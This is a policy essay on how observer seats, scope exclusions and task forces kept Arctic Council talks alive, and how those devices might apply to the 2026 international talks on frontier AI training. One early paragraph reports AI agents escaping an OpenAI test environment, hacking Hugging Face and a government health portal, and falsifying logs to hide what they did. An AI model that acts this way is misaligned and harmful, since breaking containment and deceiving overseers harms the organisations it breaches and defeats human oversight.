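# Observers, narrow scope and task forces in international talks on frontier AI training

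## The three devices, shown in the Arctic Council

Governments that distrust each other, or even deny each other's right to take part in talks, may still face a shared danger that none of them can handle alone, such as an epidemic or an oil spill that drifts across a border. Diplomats have kept talks between such governments going with three procedural devices: they limit what participants may discuss, give contested participants a lesser status, and assign the work to groups that cannot give orders. The Arctic Council, a forum of the eight states with territory in the Arctic, uses all three.

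A *forum* is any standing or one-off setting in which governments talk under agreed rules, whether or not it is a legal organisation. Its *mandate* is the text that sets what it may discuss and what it must produce. A *scope exclusion* is a clause in the mandate that keeps a named subject off the agenda. Under a *without-prejudice clause*, by contrast, the parties may touch on a dispute, but taking part or signing does not change anyone's legal position on it.

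A government, territory, company or other body is a *disputed party* if at least one participant contests its right to a seat. Forums often admit such a party as an *observer*, which attends some or all meetings but has no vote or share in consensus. The forum's rules determine whether an observer may speak or submit papers. *Consensus* means deciding without formal objection, so a government can veto a text by objecting, and one that dislikes the text but stays silent has joined the consensus.

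A *working group* is a subsidiary group that works in a particular field with no fixed end date. A *task force* gets one job and a deadline, and dissolves afterwards. Neither normally has *enforcement power*, the authority to order a party to act and to penalize it if it does not. A forum without any power to punish can still have *verification*, a means for one party to check that another is doing what it declared or promised.

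*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A *training run* is the computation that produces or improves a model. Developers use many thousands of specialised chips to pass an enormous quantity of data through a network of artificial neurons, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its output improves. Training also includes later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers adjust it to make successful behaviour more likely. Many proposed rules apply only above a *compute threshold*, a set amount of training computation.

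Governments disagree over frontier training runs because a run determines much of what a model can do before anyone outside the developer has seen it, and the same general ability is useful to business, science and armies. A government that fears a rival's next model has a reason to want limits on the rival's runs. But it also has a reason to resist limits on runs at home, which could deprive it of a lead, and inspections, which could expose secrets. Who should take part in the talks is also disputed. Private companies carry out most of the runs, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but Beijing does not recognise its government.

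### An exclusion in a footnote

The existing AI forums are too young to show how well the three devices hold up over time. The Arctic Council dates from 19 September 1996, when Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States signed the Ottawa Declaration. They set up the Council as a "high level forum" without a treaty and gave it a wide mandate covering "common arctic issues", in particular sustainable development and environmental protection.

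The Arctic Council (1996) declaration excludes military security only in a footnote to the words "common arctic issues", which reads: "The Arctic Council should not deal with matters related to military security."

The United States insisted on keeping military security out of the Arctic Council's mandate. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister at the time, gives this account, and Bloom (2026), a former State Department lawyer who helped set up the Council, confirms it in *Can the Arctic Council overcome a ‘governance vacuum’ on its own?* The two men worked for different governments and disagree about what the Arctic needs today, which makes their agreement on this point more credible. According to Bloom, Washington joined because it wanted a place with open channels to Russia, where eight states might solve problems that would be harder for two.

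The footnote is loosely drafted. It uses "should" rather than "shall", does not define military security, and names nobody to rule on doubtful cases. The Council has managed without such rulings partly because its agenda rules serve a similar purpose. Under the Rules of Procedure, which the Arctic Council (2013) revised at its ministerial meeting in Kiruna, Sweden, delegates may not discuss a matter outside the adopted agenda unless they decide otherwise, and ministers adopt their agenda by consensus of all eight states. Any member could therefore keep missiles or submarines off the agenda by objecting. Because of the footnote, no government has to object at every meeting or explain to the press why it did.

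The same rules allow one member to exclude a subject that is clearly within the mandate. In 2013 the ministers signed a declaration with a full chapter on climate change. Six years later, a ministerial meeting ended without a joint declaration for the first time, because the United States would not accept climate language (Quinn 2019, *U.S. stonewalling on climate language scuttles Arctic Council declaration*). The ministers issued a one-page statement that mentioned neither climate change nor the Paris agreement.

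*Revitalizing the Arctic Council*, a February 2026 policy brief by David Balton and Stirling Haig for Harvard's Belfer Center, recounts that the Trump administration again objected to any direct reference to climate change in May 2025. The eight states' *Romssa – Tromsø Statement* (2025) therefore acknowledges that the Arctic has warmed faster than the global average for 45 years, but never uses the words "climate change". The Council's one written exclusion, which all eight states accepted at the start, has caused far less trouble than this unwritten one, which a single member has at times imposed since.

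### Three classes of seat

The Council's second device is its ladder of seats. The Rules of Procedure fix what the holder of each seat may do:

| Seat | Holders | Attendance | Voice | Share in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic state | Eight governments | All meetings | Full; may propose agenda items and projects | Each can block |
| Permanent Participant | Six Indigenous organisations | All meetings, except when the heads of the state delegations meet privately | Full; may propose agenda items and projects | A right to full consultation, no veto |
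| Observer | Thirteen states and 25 organisations | By standing invitation, unless senior officials decide otherwise | In subsidiary bodies, after the others and at the chair's discretion; written statements to ministers | None |

The Permanent Participant category, in the middle row, is the unusual one. The founders created it to give Arctic Indigenous representatives "active participation and full consultation", and limited it to organisations with a majority Arctic Indigenous constituency. They also said there should always be fewer Permanent Participants than member states. There were three in 1996 and there are six now. With eight member states, the maximum is seven, so one place remains.

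The Arctic Council's ministerial declarations of 2004 and 2006 included a note in which the United States stated that the term "peoples" had no implications for rights under international law. The note worked as a small without-prejudice clause, letting the United States sign texts about indigenous peoples without conceding a legal point while everyone else went on using the word.

Observers have a much smaller role. The Arctic Council's manual for subsidiary bodies steers them towards working groups, where their expertise is useful and there is little politics. They may propose a project only through an Arctic state or a Permanent Participant. They may help fund it, but their combined contribution may not exceed that of the Arctic states unless the senior officials allow it, which makes it hard for a rich outsider to gain control of a programme by funding it. They should restate their interest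 in being observers every four years. They keep their status only as long as there is consensus for it among the ministers, so on a literal reading one member could end it.

The Arctic Council took years to decide which new observers to admit. According to *Non-Arctic States*, a 2012 article in the Arctic Yearbook, ministers put off the question of new permanent observers in 2009 and again at Nuuk, Greenland, in May 2011, but at Nuuk they adopted criteria and promised to apply them in 2013. *A new era in the Arctic Council's external relations?* (Graczyk and Koivurova, 2013) also treats the consensus at Nuuk as the turning point. Settling the criteria first probably helped, because eight governments can agree more easily on what an observer must accept when they are not also voting on whether to admit China.

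The Rules of 2013 list seven criteria for observers. An applicant should accept the Council's objectives, recognise "Arctic States' sovereignty, sovereign rights and jurisdiction in the Arctic", and recognise that the law of the sea already governs the Arctic Ocean. It should respect the values and traditions of the region's Indigenous peoples and be willing and able to contribute to their work. The remaining two criteria concern its Arctic expertise and its ability to support the Council. The members must take the criteria into account but are not bound by them. Still, the sovereignty criterion keeps one dispute out of the meetings, because a state that thinks the Arctic belongs to everyone has to set that view aside, at least formally, before it becomes an observer.

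At Kiruna on 15 May 2013, the ministers admitted China, India, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore as observers. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in DW's *Arctic Council admits China* (2013) that there was "no such thing as a free lunch", since observers sign up to the Council's principles. How much China gave up is open to doubt. According to GZERO Media's *The world's coldest hot spot*, Beijing declared itself a "Near-Arctic state" in 2018 and promoted a "Polar Silk Road". Neither step denies anyone's sovereignty, but both strongly suggest that China wanted to do more than observe.

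The European Union applied too, and here the Council had a disputed party in the full sense. In the Arctic Council's *Kiruna Declaration* (2013) the ministers received the application "affirmatively" and deferred the final decision until they agreed by consensus that certain members' concerns had gone away. Until then the EU "may observe Council proceedings". The ministers did not name the concerns. Bellona (2013), a Norwegian environmental organisation, relayed Eide's explanation that the EU and Canada had disputes to solve first, and that seals were a major part of them. (The EU restricts trade in seal products, which matters to Canadian Inuit hunters.)

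The formula let each side describe the result as it liked. During the meeting the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the EU had received observer status along with the six states, but explained later in the announcement that this was a decision in principle. Canada had kept its veto. Nobody had set a date for settling the matter, and it remains unsettled. The Arctic Institute (2020), a research organisation, still listed the EU as a pending observer seven years later, and in August 2026 the EU was absent from the Arctic Council's online list of observers. The interim seat made it easy for both sides to leave the question undecided. Meanwhile, the EU has continued to make Arctic policy on its own. Deutschlandfunk's *Europäische Union stellt neue Arktisstrategie vor* (2026) reported a new EU strategy for the region in October 2026.

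### Task forces and the three treaties

Six standing working groups do most of the Council's work, writing assessments and running projects on matters such as pollution monitoring, wildlife and emergencies. For a job with a definite end, the ministers set up a task force instead.

1. The Arctic states agree on the task force's composition and mandate at a ministerial meeting, by consensus.
2. The task force chooses a chair and a vice-chair for a stated period, in consultation with the Senior Arctic Officials, the diplomats who run the Council between ministerial meetings. One state may volunteer to act as secretariat.
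3. The participating states fix dates, places and agendas by consensus. If they agree, the chair may invite outside experts to particular meetings. The experts do not become observers, and the Council does not normally pay their costs.
4. The states present decide by consensus. A state that missed the meeting can object in writing within 30 days of receiving the report.
5. The task force reports to the Senior Arctic Officials, and the result goes up to the ministers.

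At Kiruna the ministers created four task forces in one declaration. One was to help set up a business forum for the region, and the Arctic Economic Council followed in 2014. The other three were to work, respectively, on cutting black carbon (soot) and methane emissions, preventing oil pollution, and scientific cooperation. The ministers gave the emissions and oil groups a deadline of the next ministerial meeting, in 2015. They also stayed vague about what the groups were expected to produce. The science group was to "work towards an arrangement", and the oil group was to develop an action plan "or other arrangement". Such wording lets a government send delegates without first deciding whether it wants a treaty.

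Task forces negotiated three treaties, on search and rescue (signed in May 2011), marine oil pollution preparedness and response (May 2013) and scientific cooperation (May 2017). The eight states are the parties to all three. The Council supplied the venue and the staff work, and in their Kiruna declaration the ministers only "announced" the oil agreement. The Council could hardly have gone further, since, according to nordics.info's *Arctic Council*, it has no budget for projects and its member states are responsible for funding them and enforcing its guidelines. The duties in the three treaties bind because governments accepted them under international law, so they do not depend on the Council continuing to function well.

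Balton, who once headed the US delegation to the Council, draws an encouraging lesson from its record. Ophaug (2026), in *Can the Arctic Council bring East and West together again?*, quotes him as saying that the United States and Russia led the work on all three agreements "at a time when the United States and Russia had problems with each other". He took part in the process and wants the Council to revive, which are reasons to discount his account somewhat. But the dates support his main point, since the states signed the science agreement three years after Russia annexed Crimea.

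The subject of the treaties matters more than who chaired the talks. Every government is better off if its neighbour's coast guard answers a distress call, and none loses much by promising that its own will. Two other task forces produced no treaty, so the number of binding agreements is still three. The one on black carbon and methane asked states to cut their own emissions, and the one on preventing oil spills dealt with their own drilling and shipping. States signed a treaty on helping each other after a spill, but not one on preventing spills. Three successes and two lesser results are too few to prove a rule, and other causes may have played a part. But the pattern fits the idea that task forces work well where states want the same thing and need help with the details, and less well where one of them would have to give something up.

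### The pause of 2022 and the Council since

Russia held the Council's rotating chair when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 3 March the other seven members paused their participation. They would not attend meetings chaired by Russia or held on Russian territory, according to *Семь бед, один совет* (2026), a review of the Council at thirty in the Russian daily Kommersant. Russia carried on alone, holding about a hundred events with guests from China, India, Brazil and other friendly states.

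Under the Council's rules, the seven could neither expel Russia nor simply continue without it. Expulsion would require a consensus that included Russia. Six states make a quorum, so the seven could have held a ministerial meeting, but their decisions would have needed Russia's written confirmation within 45 days. In the working groups and task forces, a decision stands unless the absent state objects within 30 days, so Russia could not have blocked one by staying silent.

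The Belfer Center brief describes how work resumed from the bottom up. In June 2022 the seven restarted the projects that had no direct Russian participation, roughly 60 percent of the total. Norway took over the chair in May 2023 after quiet talks with Moscow, and that September it issued guidelines allowing working groups to do business in writing. From 2024 the groups could hold regular video meetings with Russian experts taking part. Political-level contact with Russia remained off limits throughout. In May 2025 all eight states agreed on the handover to Denmark and on a work plan for 2025–2027 with 41 projects, including the first new ones since the invasion.

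The situation was much the same by the autumn of 2026. Greenland's foreign minister, Múte Bourup Egede, holds the chair for the Kingdom of Denmark (Ophaug 2026, *Greenland reflects on 30 years shaping Arctic cooperation*). In Sputnik's *West's Actions Seriously Harm Arctic Council* (2026), the Russian diplomat Vladislav Maslennikov complained that political dialogue remained suspended, that the senior officials were not meeting and that the working bodies met only remotely. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and the blame he assigns is Moscow's line, but Balton and Haig, who are not sympathetic to that line, had described the same situation in February. Kommersant reports, however, that some project participants, mostly Indigenous representatives, do meet in person. It adds that the Council has produced no significant new agreement since the pause.

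Survival in this form has drawbacks. In the Tromsø statement of 2025 the states instructed the senior officials to resume their reviews of the observers, but more than a year later the officials still had no meetings where they could do this. The video calls span so many time zones that somebody is always working at night, connections from remote villages fail, and observers can barely take part. Russia has withheld its share of the secretariat's costs since 2022. In 2025 it also blocked a workshop that the Netherlands, an observer, had offered to host on coordinating search and rescue, the subject of the Council's first treaty.

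Balton and Haig argue that the seven should at least let the working groups meet in person. Their best argument is that delegates from ten parties, including Russia, have met face to face every year since 2021 under a separate treaty on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Western governments answer that any further loosening in the Council would be a concession to Moscow and a step towards normal relations. Both can be right, because the fisheries meetings show that meeting Russian officials is possible, but the Council's prestige, which once helped it get things done, also makes a return to it look like a reward.

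### How far the Arctic case reaches

The military exclusion has been seriously tested twice, with opposite results. Donald Trump's demands for control of Greenland set the United States against Denmark over territory and bases, which is close to the excluded subject. The governments dealt with the dispute outside the Council. In late 2026, GZERO Media reported that Greenland had ratified an agreement that expands the US military presence on the island and reaffirms Danish sovereignty, and that Denmark's parliament was about to hold its final vote. The United States stayed in the Council, which a Greenlandic minister was chairing. Ukraine was never on the Council's agenda either, but the war there stopped the Council's work within days. A scope exclusion only limits what governments discuss when they meet, so it helps them keep meeting through a quarrel only if they still want to.

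The Arctic Council is good evidence that observer status with entry conditions can bring in powerful outsiders without giving them a veto. The EU's thirteen-year wait shows the risk of interim arrangements with no end date. The task forces suggest that a group with no power over anyone can draft binding law if the states already want roughly the same thing.

All of this is weak evidence for talks on AI training. The Council has only eight members, and even so, one objection has been enough to block a declaration. The Arctic states could make recognition of their sovereignty a condition of a seat because most of the world already accepted it. No group of governments has a comparable claim to AI, so the countries that lead in it would have a weaker basis for setting conditions for the rest.

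A bigger difference is which subjects the talks can cover. The Arctic Council's drafters could exclude military matters and still leave plenty of useful work, because rescue helicopters and missile batteries are separate things managed by different people. But a single AI training run may produce a model that both a hospital and an army can use, so talks that excluded everything of military importance might have to exclude the training run itself.

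The Arctic states were also not racing each other in the subjects they took up. No state gained an advantage over its neighbours by responding slowly to a distress call, and none lost a strategic position during the four years between the science mandate and the signed agreement. With AI training, by contrast, a government that holds back during the talks may fall behind one that does not, and a government that is ahead may find it convenient for the talks to go on without a result.

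## Choosing the forum: the AI talks that exist at the end of 2026

The eight Arctic states built a new forum around the subjects they were ready to discuss. A government that wants talks on frontier training at the end of 2026 has more existing options than they did. It has to pick one of about ten AI forums, declarations and proposals, or justify adding another. The choice depends on what each forum may discuss, who takes part, which groups do its work and what it can compel anyone to do.

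### Why governments are talking about training

In July 2026 a large number of AI agents (models that carry out long series of actions on computers by themselves) escaped a test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents penetrated the site during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, citing Reuters. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Two other American developers, Anthropic and Meta, revealed that their models had also hacked outside organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

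Most of these models did the damage while their developers were testing them. A rule that covers only public release would have missed it, so attention moved back towards training and testing. The Australian case also gave governments a clear reason to talk to each other, because an American company's software had got into another state's records.

The warnings then became more severe. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 percent. Within days Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, the heads of three leading developers, called for slower development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* made the speed of development a subject of public debate.

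Amodei asked for less when he addressed governments directly, at the UN Security Council on 23 September. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) gives his proposals. He proposed that states begin with targeted agreements that everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted them to build evaluation and verification systems that keep up with the technology, so that each state can see what frontier models can do and check the others' promises, and to agree on common tests and a system for reporting serious incidents to each other. None of this would limit a training run, although verification would have to be in place before rivals could trust any limit.

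### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese companies develop most frontier models, so the smallest forum, talks between their two governments, may matter most. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said at the time that the aim was a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

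Trade negotiators decided how the dialogue would be organized when they met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, days before Trump received Xi at the White House. China's commerce ministry says in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that the negotiators placed it under the existing trade consultations, with Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in charge, and that the two sides have already held a first session.

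The advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He meet often, have direct access to their presidents, and don't have to create a new institution. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could now derail the AI talks too. The September summit extended the two countries' trade truce by only two months, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 16 November, three days before the presidents were due to meet again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The meeting went ahead, which is slight evidence that the arrangement can withstand some strain.

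The dialogue's mandate is short. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange was to take place by November 2026. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The fact sheet doesn't mention training, but it doesn't exclude any topic.

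Nobody has yet said publicly what counts as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing a report on, and probably assign technical staff to handle it. He thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

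These two triggers would produce very different channels. Triolo's would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, but not the breach in Australia. Chan's might go unused for years. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. The channel comes closest to training when it deals with research accidents. A government that reports one also reveals something about what its companies are building.

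The dialogue has two names. The White House calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. It says both countries agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" on the Monday after the summit. Xi still spoke of artificial intelligence in November.

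So far the double name has done no harm. As with the American note on the word "peoples" in the Arctic Council's declarations, each side keeps its own term and the meetings go on. The name could cause trouble if the parties later wanted to write a rule, because the Trump administration applies "SI" to artificial intelligence in general, while many engineers reserve "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. A text on training would need its own definition of the models it covers, whatever the forum is called.

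Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's content in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying that it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement in command. He had earlier mentioned protocols for uncontrollable agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Testing before release is closely related to training, because developers test a model during and just after its training run, but exchanging methods would not limit what either side trains.

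The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing safety risks and keeping the technology under human control, but names no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article raises the question of whether human involvement would mean a commander approving a whole operation or every single strike.

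The understanding therefore rests on one government's account of a conversation. Xi and Joe Biden set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed for more than a year. Still, the later conversation shows that the two presidents are willing to discuss the military use of AI, which the UN's AI forum is not allowed to do.

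United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), an article in a Taiwanese newspaper, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. The two teams had already gone back and forth, online and in person, over the agenda and who would attend. Whether the round met that day remains unconfirmed. (Some press reports called it the inaugural meeting, but Beijing counts the September session as the first.)

The dialogue can't compel either side to do anything, and those who follow it closely don't expect it to. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

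### The United Nations

At the other end of the scale, every UN member has a seat in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, along with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and limited both to the non-military domain. As with the Arctic Council's footnote, governments could agree to the forum because it posed no threat to their armed forces.

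The Panel has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year it writes a summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it may tell governments what the research shows about opportunities, risks and effects, but not what they should do. The UN's climate panel works under almost the same rule, which is hard to follow in practice. On 21 September 2026 the AI Panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" and called on governments and companies to adapt them, which is a mild prescription.

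The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others exchange views. At the end, its two co-chairs write a summary that commits nobody to anything. The first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, followed this format and did not settle whether the world needs a standing institution for frontier AI. In September, 20 governments were still asking UN members to "explore creating" one.

A chair could reasonably allow talks on training under the non-military limit, because a company that trains a general-purpose model for paying customers is doing civilian work. A government that disliked the subject could object that the same model will serve its army, and the resolution does not assign anyone to settle the dispute. The Panel has an easier task, because it can describe the risks of training runs without proposing a limit on them.

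France brought AI before the UN Security Council on 23 September. Under the UN Charter, the Council can bind every member state and impose sanctions, but the United States and China each hold a veto, so it could enforce a limit on training only if both had already accepted it.

### Summits, the G7 and China's proposed organisation

The United Kingdom held the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. Each summit's host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. The series has no permanent secretariat and no power over anyone, but it did lead to a network of government institutes that test AI models.

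Its most relevant text on training came from companies. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, one of them Chinese, promised to set risk thresholds for their models and not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is a conditional limit on training, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

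Governments' positions meanwhile diverged. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries including China signed the declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned there against regulation that could hold AI back. India took over as host for 2026. China has signed under both formats, while American support disappeared with a change of administration. A convener who relies on the summits can easily adjust the invitation list but can't assume that a government that signed the last text will sign the next one.

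The G7 has discussed a different model, a standards forum like the Financial Stability Board. The G20 set up that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its standards have no legal force until members write them into their own rules. An AI version could start with the G7 countries and their companies, whose heads met G7 leaders at the Évian summit in June 2026. China belongs to the board but not to the G7, so its inclusion would depend on which group's membership the AI forum followed.

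The British prime minister has said he would rather develop AI safety standards in the G20, which the United Kingdom chairs in 2027. That would put both the United States and China in the same talks, along with a dozen other large economies.

China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi promoted at the APEC summit in November 2025 and which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. According to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, Xi said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". The proposal appeals to countries that worry more about access to AI than about its dangers. As a forum for negotiating limits on training, it would have the same weakness as a body based in Washington, because one of the two leading competitors would host it.

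### The September and November calls

Two declarations in the autumn of 2026 were attempts to bring governments together without waiting for the United States or China. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the first on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York. It calls on companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its most ambitious request is that UN members explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

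Press counts of the signatory countries range from 20 to 22. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), carried 22 names on the day of its launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, so the names represent 20 countries and the Commission. The Finnish president's office also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries in its announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The call was open to new signatures, so another government may have joined by then. DCNews reports 22 states in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman"*, probably because it counted people.

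The list includes Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but at the launch it did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom or France. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text isn't binding and doesn't specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting. The text also contains no request for anyone to slow down.

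The two initiators do not quite agree on the forum. DCNews, citing a Politico interview, reports that Stubb would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wants to keep the options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN label. Støre wants the G7 and the G20 to take it up because he finds them more focused. They left this unsettled and still won the support of 20 governments, which suggests that agreeing on a function first is easier. As a result, however, no forum has yet been given the job.

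France held its own meeting in Paris in November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from eight other countries among some fifty participants, along with Bessent, the heads of several AI companies, researchers, and representatives of the UN and civil society. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security, which both states and companies signed.

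Far fewer guests signed than attended. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office, names six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France, the host of the Paris meeting, had already signed the September call. Leaders from Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom attended, but their countries are not on the list. The United States did not sign either, although Bessent was there.

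Ten companies signed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and France's Mistral AI. They promised to publish what they know about their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to create ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, and to set up secure channels for whistleblowers. Both sides will work on a common evaluation framework, with special attention to cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. They plan to publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository and to study whether they need a dedicated mechanism for cooperation.

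The Paris call has more practical content than the September one because the companies that hold the models have agreed to open them to testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. The promises also don't prevent a developer from starting a larger training run.

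### A finished treaty at the Council of Europe

One negotiation on AI has already produced a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. The drafters used all three devices that the Arctic Council uses.

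The negotiators began by narrowing the convention's scope. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law, and it does not cover national defence at all. A less well-known clause, which matters more for training, excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This clause excludes an ordinary training run. A test in which agents break into a health data portal arguably meets the exception, but no government has used that interpretation.

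The participants were unusual too. All five of the Council of Europe's observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States) joined the talks, along with six other countries from outside the organisation. They had no vote as members, but an observer whose signature everyone wants can have more say than many full members. The Europeans badly wanted American participation, which gave Washington a great deal of influence. The final text binds public authorities but lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, a freedom the United States had pushed for.

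Non-governmental observers fared worse. Civil society groups had seats in the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which was responsible for the treaty, but in January 2023 the committee moved the writing into a drafting group open only to states that might become parties. The news outlet Euractiv reported at the time that the United States had asked for this to avoid revealing its negotiating positions to outsiders. The groups could still comment in the full committee, but by then the delegates had usually made their bargains.

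The drafting group is the closest parallel in AI to an Arctic task force, and it produced a binding convention. Each state reports to a conference of the parties on what it has done, but there are no penalties. The case shows that observers, narrow scope and task forces can produce binding law on AI within a few years. The trade-offs were that China had no seat and that the convention does not cover defence or most of what happens inside a developer's data centre before release.

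### What Washington and Beijing say about slowing down

Trump explicitly rejects the idea. After the September summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he did not want to open American technology to China while his country was ahead by a year or more. In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, but added that "we have to watch it".

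Trump's administration treats safety as separate from the AI race. In the Epoch Times article *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the United States must stay ahead, and that keeping a human involved in major military operations has nothing to do with competition. The article also reports that Trump told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as the rules do not destroy trillions of dollars of value. On this view, the two governments could agree on how to test or use a model while each remains free to build the next one as fast as it can.

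Beijing uses different vocabulary. Guo said in May that the two countries should work together on "the development and governance of AI", listing development first. In September he called the dialogue a pathway to "AI for good and for all" and repeated that the UN should have the central role in a fairer system of global governance. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more coordination to guard against safety risks and to keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

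China does not call for a slowdown, at home or abroad, in any of these statements, and neither it nor the United States has offered to train less. The Chinese statements are friendlier to international rules than Trump's, but a country that believes it can still catch up has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place.

### Two governments, a few or all of them

The table below compares the existing options. Its last column covers only limits on training models, since several of these texts do deal with testing.

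| Forum or text | May discuss | Who takes part | Groups | Can compel | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Risks and benefits of AI | Two governments | Two lead officials and their teams; incident channel planned | Nothing | Neither named nor excluded |
| UN Dialogue and Panel | Non-military AI | All UN members; forty independent experts on the Panel | The Panel itself | Nothing | Not named; military use excluded |
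| AI summits | Whatever the host proposes | Governments and companies the host invites | Network of testing institutes | Nothing | Only in the companies' Seoul promises |
| G7 standards forum (idea) | Standards for AI | G7 at first, others possible | Not settled | Nothing, on the model of the Financial Stability Board | Not settled |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (as proposed in 2025) | Governance and cooperation | Open to interested states | Not settled | Not settled | Not named |
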